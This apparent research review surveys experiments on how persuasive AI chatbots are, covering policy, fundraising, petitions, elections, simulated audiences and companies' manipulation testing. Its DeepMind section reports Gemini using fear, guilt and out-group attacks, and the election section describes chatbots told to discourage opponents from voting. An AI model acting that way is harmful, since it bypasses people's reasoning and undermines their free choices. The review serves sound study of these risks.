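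When limited to responses of human speed and length, AI tied with coached champion debaters who had spent many hours preparing and practising (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted version, so its lead over the best-trained humans seems to come from the speed and length of its responses. Even with these limits, a campaign could run thousands of copies of the AI at once.

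This test, like others that shorten messages, changed several things at once. Replies became shorter and slower, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Persuadees' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. They rated the partner's arguments and how much they had learned each about 12 points lower out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 or 7. They also found the slower AI more human.

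### What the number of claims can explain

Claim density had predicted persuasion in the UK study of 19 models, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether it could also explain the difference between AI and human persuaders. Across their groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. They then ran a regression, a statistical model that predicted each persuadee's final attitude from, among other things, the starting attitude, the logarithm of the number of claims, and whether the persuader was human or AI. Because of the logarithm, going from 5 claims to 10 changes the prediction as much as going from 20 to 40.

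If AI had an advantage beyond its claims, a gap between AI and humans should have remained after the regression accounted for claims. The remaining gap was about one point, which could be chance, and its direction depended on whether the researchers included the speed-limited AI.

This is consistent with claims producing AI's lead but, as in the UK study, the number of claims was not randomly assigned. AI made far more claims than humans on average, so the regression could not easily separate the effect of making many claims from the effects of other differences in AI's writing, such as its length and fluency. The number of claims also depends partly on the person being persuaded, since someone who is starting to agree may keep talking for longer and so hear more claims.

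The result for the speed-limited AI fits the theory poorly. The debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 extra claims, so they must have made roughly three claims per conversation before coaching and four to five afterwards. The limited AI made about 12 and did no better. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they benefited from other skills that the AI lacked at that length.

### Campaign advertisements, and models that facts do not help

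Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the information prompt does not help every model. They ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people in August and November 2025, testing seven models on two American policies: a $15 minimum wage and lower, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants talked to a model given the same kind of information prompt, and others to a model told only to persuade. The figures show how many more people per hundred took the model's side than in the control group.

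| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for the drop in GPT is stronger, especially for GPT-4.1, whose estimates are more precise. But in the UK study the prompt made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive, so the drop can't be a fixed feature of OpenAI's models. The prompt's effect may depend on the issue as well as the model. The prompt may also have held back GPT-5.4 in the contest with human experts.

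To look for reasons, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. Chen and colleagues stress that this analysis is only correlational. A model may well suggest a petition only after someone starts to agree, in which case the attitude change would be causing the call to action.

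The same experiments compared AI with ordinary campaign material. On immigration, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, AI increased opposition by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples, which makes this comparison weaker than the one on immigration. AI also had much more time to make its case. A typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the model, and a viewer might watch several advertisements in that time.

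In the November experiment, the models always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 26% of participants when it argued for the more liberal position and 12% when it argued for the more conservative one. The other models showed the same pattern. Conservatives may have been easier to persuade, or the liberal arguments may have been better on these two issues. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each position was argued only to people who opposed it.

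### Why earlier comparisons were closer

Evidence from before these experiments suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no detectable difference, with AI ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). If answers varied as much as in the worked example, the top of that interval would be about 2.6 points, well below AI's lead over the debaters.

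The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues includes only studies collected up to May 2025. Five of its twelve estimates came from older models, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single written messages rather than live chats. A person writing a single message has time to draft it, so AI gains little from being able to write 300 words in a second. The throughput experiment suggests that this speed matters most in live chats.

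The combined estimates also varied much more than chance would produce. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, topic and format together, conversations favoured AI more than single messages did. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates the effects of five factors from only twelve results.

Experiments with live opponents gave mixed results. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* paired people with either GPT-4 or another participant for a short debate. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that did not tie. *This House Debates AI* set Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, and the model won 51.2% of them. Raters in those formal debates judged who had debated better, and the better debater may not be the one who would change more minds.

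In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the correct or the incorrect option. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' advice 59.9% of the time.

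Those percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the effect. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly one point per question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no detectable difference. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to discount the AI once they had seen that it was unreliable. People have much less chance to learn this in a single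 conversation about one policy, particularly when they can't check the answer.

The lead also did not hold for every model. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was no more persuasive overall than the humans, although Liu and colleagues had to compare it with human persuaders from the earlier experiment.

### Raising money

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured behaviour by having persuadees decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Persuadees first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a model about a neutral topic. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

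In the June version of the paper, canvassers raised 6.4 pence more per person than the neutral chat, and AI raised 17.2 pence more than the neutral chat, a difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). More people gave something after talking to AI, and those who gave donated more. The researchers described AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence.

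Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the study overstates this result. Giving away part of a £1 windfall may have little in common with an ordinary donation. The firm's record supports this objection, since it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and people presumably think harder about £36 of their own money. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, which may have kept them from using much of their experience.

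The researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus at the follow-up, a median of four and a half months later. By then, the conversations had no detectable effect on donations.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

The information prompt that changes opinions may not be the best way to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk to a model about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

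Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used different prompts and newer models. These are large effects, though signing takes only a minute and the participants were already being paid for their time.

A prompt or model's effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few conditions. The second result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

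In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it produced about as many signatures. In the second, it increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies increased it by 23.7. Every strategy increased signing, and the choice of strategy affected signing less than it affected opinions.

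This may be partly because the two effects appeared in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A test that measures only opinions would therefore miss much of the effect a chatbot can have on a committed audience that already agrees with it. These people have little room to move on an agreement scale, but many have not yet acted on what they believe.

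## How AI companies test for harmful manipulation

A chatbot can change many minds without doing harm, for example by making good arguments. AI companies therefore also want to know how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which bypass a person's ability to reason, and whether those tactics succeed. The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested both in nine experiments with 10,101 people, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. On political questions, telling the model to manipulate made it use manipulative tactics more than three times as often but changed few additional minds.

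### The protocol

The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Each one followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave a starting view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal, such as ending federal funding for public broadcasters in the US. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.
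2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some turned over cards with short written arguments. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions not to deceive or invent information. The rest talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
3. The conversations lasted at least five turns, after which participants gave their view again.
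4. Participants then had two chances to act. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also give up part of a bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement, or stake it on their chosen investment.

The charities, funds and supplements did not exist, and the researchers told participants this afterwards. Participants believed their money was at stake, so these choices are better evidence of behaviour than answers about what they would do.

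Both the cards and the models' arguments were mostly one-sided, so comparing a model with the cards measures what conversation adds to a short one-sided text. In the British experiments on political persuasion, most of the control group chatted about something unrelated. Effects from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

### Scoring efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy, or success in changing minds and behaviour, with yes/no outcomes instead of average movement. For people who started on the opposite side of the scale from the position they were about to hear, the outcome was whether they crossed the midpoint. For everyone else, it was whether they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale.

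For someone who starts at 40, a model arguing in favour succeeds if that person ends at 51, and a model arguing against succeeds if they end at 20 or below. This scoring can hide movement among committed opponents. Someone who goes from 5 to 45 counts as unpersuaded, despite moving much further than someone who goes from 40 to 51.

The researchers reported results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people changed sides and 175 did not after talking to the model with the manipulation prompt. With the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not. The odds ratio is

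(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44.

The shares of people who changed sides were 65% and 35%, a difference of 30 percentage points, so the 3.44 figure does not mean that 3.44 times as many people changed sides. The table gives the shares, calculated from the published counts.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Goal only | Manipulation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
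| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened existing view | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | Policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up or staked money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
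| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more views than the cards did. The effects on behaviour were smaller, and only the increases in petition signing and in staking money on an investment were statistically significant. Participants saw a petition that matched their final view, and a signature counted only if the petition also matched the model's goal. Some of the increase in signatures may therefore reflect changed views rather than a greater willingness to sign.

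### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, or how often the model used manipulative tactics, by looking for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attacks on an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions, and attempts to make them doubt others, such as the news media. A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations and marked any of these tactics it found.

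The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies with the manipulation prompt. It still did so in 8.8% of replies when it had only a goal and instructions not to deceive. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, attacks on an out-group and appeals to guilt.

These percentages depend on how well the second model recognises manipulation. It agreed with experts on 94.8% of a set of clear examples. On a harder set, built from replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57.3% of the time. People also disagreed with each other about the hard cases. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with the ordinary raters. The manipulation prompt almost certainly increased the use of these tactics, given the large gap between 30.3% and 8.8%,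 but the exact rates are uncertain.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more persuasion

On policy, the manipulation prompt more than tripled the use of these tactics, but the share of opponents who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%. Donations hardly differed, at 14.7% and 14.6%. With about 500 opponents in each group, chance could shift the difference in the share who changed sides by about six points either way, so manipulation could still have modestly increased that share.

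One likely reason is that both versions of the model were arguing a case. Efficacy includes any change of mind, whatever caused it, and the British experiments suggest that facts and arguments account for much of the persuasion. Even with the manipulation prompt, about 70% of replies contained none of the eight tactics.

The tactics may also have worked against each other. People were less likely to change their views in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked an out-group or encouraged doubt about other sources. No tactic had a detectable relationship with behaviour. However, individual tactics were not assigned at random, and a model may turn to fear or guilt when someone is already resisting, so the resistance may have led to these appeals rather than resulted from them.

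In health, the manipulation prompt clearly increased the share of people who changed their preference, from 41% when the model had only a goal to 55%. But the researchers had checked their automated judge only on policy conversations, so they did not count tactics in health. The conclusion that propensity is a poor guide to efficacy therefore rests mainly on one subject, and there are no propensity data for health, where the two might have risen together. The prompt may also have changed more than the model's tactics, since health participants rated the model as more knowledgeable when it had the prompt.

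### Why results did not carry over between subjects

The model with the manipulation prompt had its largest effect relative to the cards in finance, where the odds ratio for changing sides was 3.44. The ratio was 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. A company that tested only health might have concluded that its model was little more persuasive than a few written reviews.

Some of this difference comes from the cards. In health, 55% of people changed sides after talking to the model with the manipulation prompt, compared with 49% in policy. Health still ranks last because the cards there were also persuasive, strengthening the views of 58% of people, but only 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, may have been more appealing than the financial analysts' opinions used in finance.

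The model also seems to have performed worse in health. When it had only a goal, participants rated its knowledge 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. The researchers think its safety training on health topics may have kept it close to the information in its instructions. It also had less to draw on, since there is no research on an invented supplement but there are plenty of arguments about real policies. The experiments did not test these explanations separately.

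### Differences between countries

The experiments included 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Across the three subjects and four outcomes, Indian participants differed detectably from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. According to the paper's list of tests, British and American participants differed in 5 of 12 comparisons. Indians were more likely to sign up or pay in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

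Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that results from one country may not apply in another, but these tests don't show that the model was more persuasive in some countries than in others. The researchers pooled the conditions before comparing countries, so they measured how often people signed or paid, not how much the model increased those rates. Indians might be more willing to sign a petition, whoever argues for it. The policies and the size of the bonus also differed between countries.

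### What companies do with the results

DeepMind tests for manipulation partly to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

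The level is still exploratory in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). If a model reached it, Google would have to make a documented case that its safeguards made the risk acceptable before releasing the model publicly. Google also recommends protecting such a model from theft to the same standard as one that could help with cyberattacks. It argues that stricter security is unnecessary because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

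Google doesn't specify how many people a model would have to persuade to cross this threshold, and it would be hard to derive a number from the DeepMind experiments. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to test whether a model can, so they measured small choices people made minutes after a conversation. To estimate the risk of severe harm from those choices, Google has to judge how many people a misused model would reach, what it would persuade them to do, and how long the effect would last. King (2026) also cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

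King writes that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people "might be more susceptible to influence". Theories of motivated reasoning suggest that people would be less susceptible, at least when a model argues against those beliefs. The existing experiments don't show which is right, because the researchers did not report results by strength of political or religious commitment.

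OpenAI has moved in the other direction. In an earlier version of its safety framework, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It removed persuasion in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five conditions before the company tracks it:

- there is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm;
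- tests can measure the relevant ability;
- the harm would be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars;
- the harm would not be possible with tools that existed before advanced AI;
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to repair.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but it does not say which ones persuasion fails. The last is an obvious candidate, since opinions usually change slowly and people can try to change them back. The definition of severe harm would also exclude a manipulated election unless it led to mass casualties or enormous financial losses. OpenAI adds that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's remaining measures: rules for how its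 models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

Those measures can reduce harm, but outsiders cannot learn from them how persuasive a new model is. OpenAI promises to publish test results for the risks it tracks when it releases a major model, but that promise no longer covers persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks that need more research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was less critical, suggesting in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

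European rules give companies another reason to test for harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. *AI Act Documents*, by the experts who led the drafting, explains that the code's safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that they must also describe how each risk they identify could arise in practice. A company that signs the code therefore has to consider manipulation even if its own framework doesn't cover persuasion.

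### Judging the text instead of the audience

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive for companies that release models every few months. A cheaper method is to have people or models judge how persuasive a text is. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* how much the result depends on the judge. They collected 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium.

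Paid raters compared excerpts from the debates and chose the more persuasive speaker. In the ranking based on their 9,702 judgements, all nine AI systems placed above every student. The researchers also used a program that followed formal rules of argument, under which a debater lost by withdrawing their opening claim or accepting the opponent's. Under these rules, the AI systems did substantially worse and the students were competitive.

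The raters often disagreed, and their agreement was 0.188 on the same kind of scale that DeepMind used. More importantly, neither method measured whether anyone changed their mind.

### Models that play the audience

Another approach is to have a model play the person being persuaded. DeepMind did this alongside its human experiments, telling a model to act as a participant with high or low expertise and high or low resistance. With these simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies under the manipulation prompt and in 22.3% when it was given only a goal. The rates with real people were less than half as high. The two prompts ranked the same in both settings, but a company that relied on simulation would have greatly overestimated how often the model manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues think that real and simulated participants behave differently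 in conversation. The researchers could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no person would read its replies.

A simulated persuadee is more useful if it changes its mind the way people do. To check whether one does, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, first recorded how people's beliefs change during a conversation. American participants rated a statement such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100, then rated it again after each message from GPT-5, which argued against their view.

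The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how beliefs changed. The 44 people in the first group moved an average of about 4 points towards the model's position, while the 40 in the second moved an average of about 44 points. The average across both groups, roughly 23 points, describes neither well. People who moved a lot usually did so early and then moved part of the way back. The sorting method will split any set of results into groups, so it does not prove that there are two distinct kinds of people. Asking for a rating after every message may also have affected the answers.

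Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee that keeps its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For each statement, the network contains a few related beliefs. Someone who thinks that short videos reduce attention spans, for example, is more likely to think that social media make people stupid. After each message, the simulation works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It rates how strongly each claim supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
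2. The program adjusts the probabilities. Each claim has more or less effect depending on its relevance and on whether this simulated person responds to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

A simplified example shows how a change in one belief affects another. Suppose the simulated person gives a 40% probability to the idea that short videos reduce attention spans. They think it 70% likely that social media make people stupid if that idea is true, and 30% likely if it is false. Their overall belief in the statement is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%. The persuader then cites evidence that would be twice as likely if short videos did reduce attention spans. By Bayes' rule, the 40% rises to about 57%, and belief in the statement becomes

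0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.3 ≈ 53%.

The persuader has moved the person by 7 points without mentioning stupidity.

### How well simulations match people

Moore and colleagues compared this network with ordinary language models prompted to play a persuadee. They had GPT-5.4 rate how human each conversation and its belief changes seemed. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100, the network 81.3 and an ordinary model 64.7. These ratings are a language model's judgment, so they don't establish that the network behaves like a person.

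A stricter test started each simulation with beliefs similar to a real participant's and compared their final beliefs. The methods performed almost equally, with an average error of 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both versions of the ordinary model, where 1 is the largest possible error. Using another real participant's final beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. People with similar starting beliefs can react very differently, so a simulation that gives a typical answer may have a lower error than a real person without reproducing how people vary. The test covered only one statement and 76 people.

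A more obvious fault of the ordinary models was that repetition alone could persuade them. Moore and colleagues tried a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, this moved an ordinary model's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's actual arguments hardly moved it. The researchers then ranked six persuaders, including recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The naive persuader came first or second against ordinary simulated audiences but last against the network. A company that tests on ordinary simulated audiences could therefore misjudge which of its models is most persuasive, or even train a model to use tactics that work only on other models.

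The network is not designed to represent how much people trust the persuader or whether they feel that an argument threatens their identity. These are two of the main reasons to expect committed audiences to resist persuasion.

A simulated audience can also be too rational. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders could get a bot to choose one of three policy proposals. The bot changed its choice only when new information showed that another proposal suited its goals better. When the persuaders had to find out for themselves what the bot knew and wanted, o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. With a human audience, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, although its lead was statistically clear only when the persuaders could see what their audience knew and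 wanted. A safety test that used only the rational bot could have made o3 look harmless.

### Simulated groups and group norms

To predict how a committed audience would react, a simulation would also need to reproduce the pressure to agree with one's own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this pressure. The researchers asked 12 models questions with a single correct answer and showed them the answers of seven other participants, who had all chosen the same wrong one. They varied whether the seven belonged to the model's own group, which was defined by an arbitrary colour, by being an AI or a human, or by model family.

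The table shows how often models gave up their own answer for the majority's wrong one, averaged over the three kinds of group. The human figures come from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues.

| Who gave the wrong answer | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| Members of the same group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Members of another group | 8% | 7.6% |

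The models moved in the same directions as people but by much less. When their own group gave the wrong answer, people became 81% more likely to adopt it, and models only 26% more likely. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their conformity without group labels fell to 6.7%, and the average effects of group membership became too small to distinguish from chance.

The models also reacted to dissent differently than people did. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, a single person who gave the correct answer reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, a dissenter from their own group made almost no difference when the rest of that group was wrong, leaving conformity at 16.4%. A dissenter from the other group raised it to 21.4%. Asch's participants had no group labels, so the comparison is not exact.

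These results are only indirect evidence about simulated voters or believers. Soffer and colleagues gave the models simple labels and factual questions, but did not ask them to play members of a party or a faith, whose norms concern values as well as facts. A model playing a Republican or a Catholic might conform more strongly, or just repeat a stereotype of such a person's beliefs. Until researchers compare simulated members with real ones, simulations could be badly wrong about what happens when one member of a group publicly disagrees with the rest.

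## Voters who already have a candidate

A voter who already has a candidate should be harder to move than someone with an opinion about a single policy, because the choice is usually tied to a party and years of news about the candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots moved people towards a candidate they opposed in all three countries, but Americans moved much less than Canadians and Poles.

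### How the experiments worked

In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were that day. Half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and half picked a personal quality such as integrity or competence. Everyone wrote a few sentences about why their choice mattered and how the candidates compared.

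Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Harris or Trump. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had the participant's ratings and written answers. It was instructed to be polite, positive and fact-based. Besides arguing for its candidate, it was instructed to encourage that candidate's supporters to vote and to give the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay at home. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

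In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one that favoured either Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or the conservative Karol Nawrocki. Everyone in both experiments discussed a policy, and the chatbots no longer discouraged anyone from voting.

None of the three election experiments had a control group that talked about something neutral, so the results are either the change in people's answers from before the conversation to after it, or the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots. The gap is the fairer comparison, but it combines the effects of both chatbots. In Canada, one chatbot moved people an average of 4.6 points towards Carney and the other moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre, so the gap was about 10 points.

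The Canadian and Polish figures in the table are for chatbots with the standard instructions, except in the row on facts.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement among the other candidate's supporters (points) | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | about 10 | about 10 |
| Gap between opposing chatbots (points, 95% interval) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
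| Same gap when the chatbots could not use facts | not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Gap in share voting for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Gap in share voting for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Share choosing either of the two candidates afterwards | about 90% | about 80% | about 50% |

### Preferences, votes and turnout

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) highlights the largest American shift, in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved less in every country. In the American experiment, most of these supporters started at or very near the end of the scale, so they had little or no room to move further.

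A voter's support for Trump can fall from 100 to 96 without changing their vote, so a referee asked in the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) how many people had switched. From before the conversation to after it, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Some of these voters had previously supported third parties or had not planned to vote, rather than switching from the other main candidate. When Polish participants considered a run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, the two candidates' shares differed by 11 and 13 points depending on which candidate the chatbot supported.

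The chatbots had a larger effect on supporters' intention to vote. After talking to a chatbot that shared their preference, Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters rated theirs 2.6 points higher. The chatbots' attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect. In Canada, the researchers found no clear overall increase in supporters' intention to vote, and in Poland they found an increase only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

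The American conversations did not change feelings about the parties. Afterwards, people who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates gave Democrats almost identical ratings, and their ratings of Republicans differed by 0.3 points out of 100. In Canada, the corresponding gaps were 2 points for the Liberals and 4 for the Conservatives. Some Americans apparently came to think a little better of the other side's candidate without feeling any warmer towards that candidate's party.

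### A month later

About 84% of the American participants answered again, on average 41 days later. Lin and colleagues estimate that roughly a third of the effect on candidate preference remained, based on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up.

This method detects small lasting changes more easily than a comparison of groups, but it loses the benefit of random assignment. Writing about an issue might give someone second thoughts, and that shift could last even if the chatbot had no part in it. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, the remaining gap was 26% of the original, which is less than one point on the scale and could be due to chance.

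The share who intended to vote for Harris still differed by 3.0 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the share for Trump did not differ (−2.6 to 2.6). The researchers report no follow-up in Canada or Poland, so it is unclear whether the larger effects there lasted.

### Taking away the facts

In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some chatbots not to use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. This cut the gap between opposing chatbots by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so this is stronger evidence than the correlation between claims and persuasion in the UK study of 19 models.

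The prompt that barred the chatbots from using facts also banned counterevidence and critical thinking, and a referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* called it "extremely lobotomizing". The restricted chatbots told more stories and answered fewer objections in advance. One compared the economy to a ship in rough water, with Carney as its captain, and then to a garden, with Carney as the gardener. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot persuades much less without reasoned argument, and facts are probably a large part of such argument. To isolate the effect of facts, researchers would need a chatbot that could reason and answer objections but not cite evidence.

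Other changes to the instructions mattered less. Polish chatbots that ignored the participant's own concerns produced a gap 1.6 points smaller than the standard one, and chatbots with no advice on how to persuade produced one 1.8 points smaller. Either difference could be due to chance.

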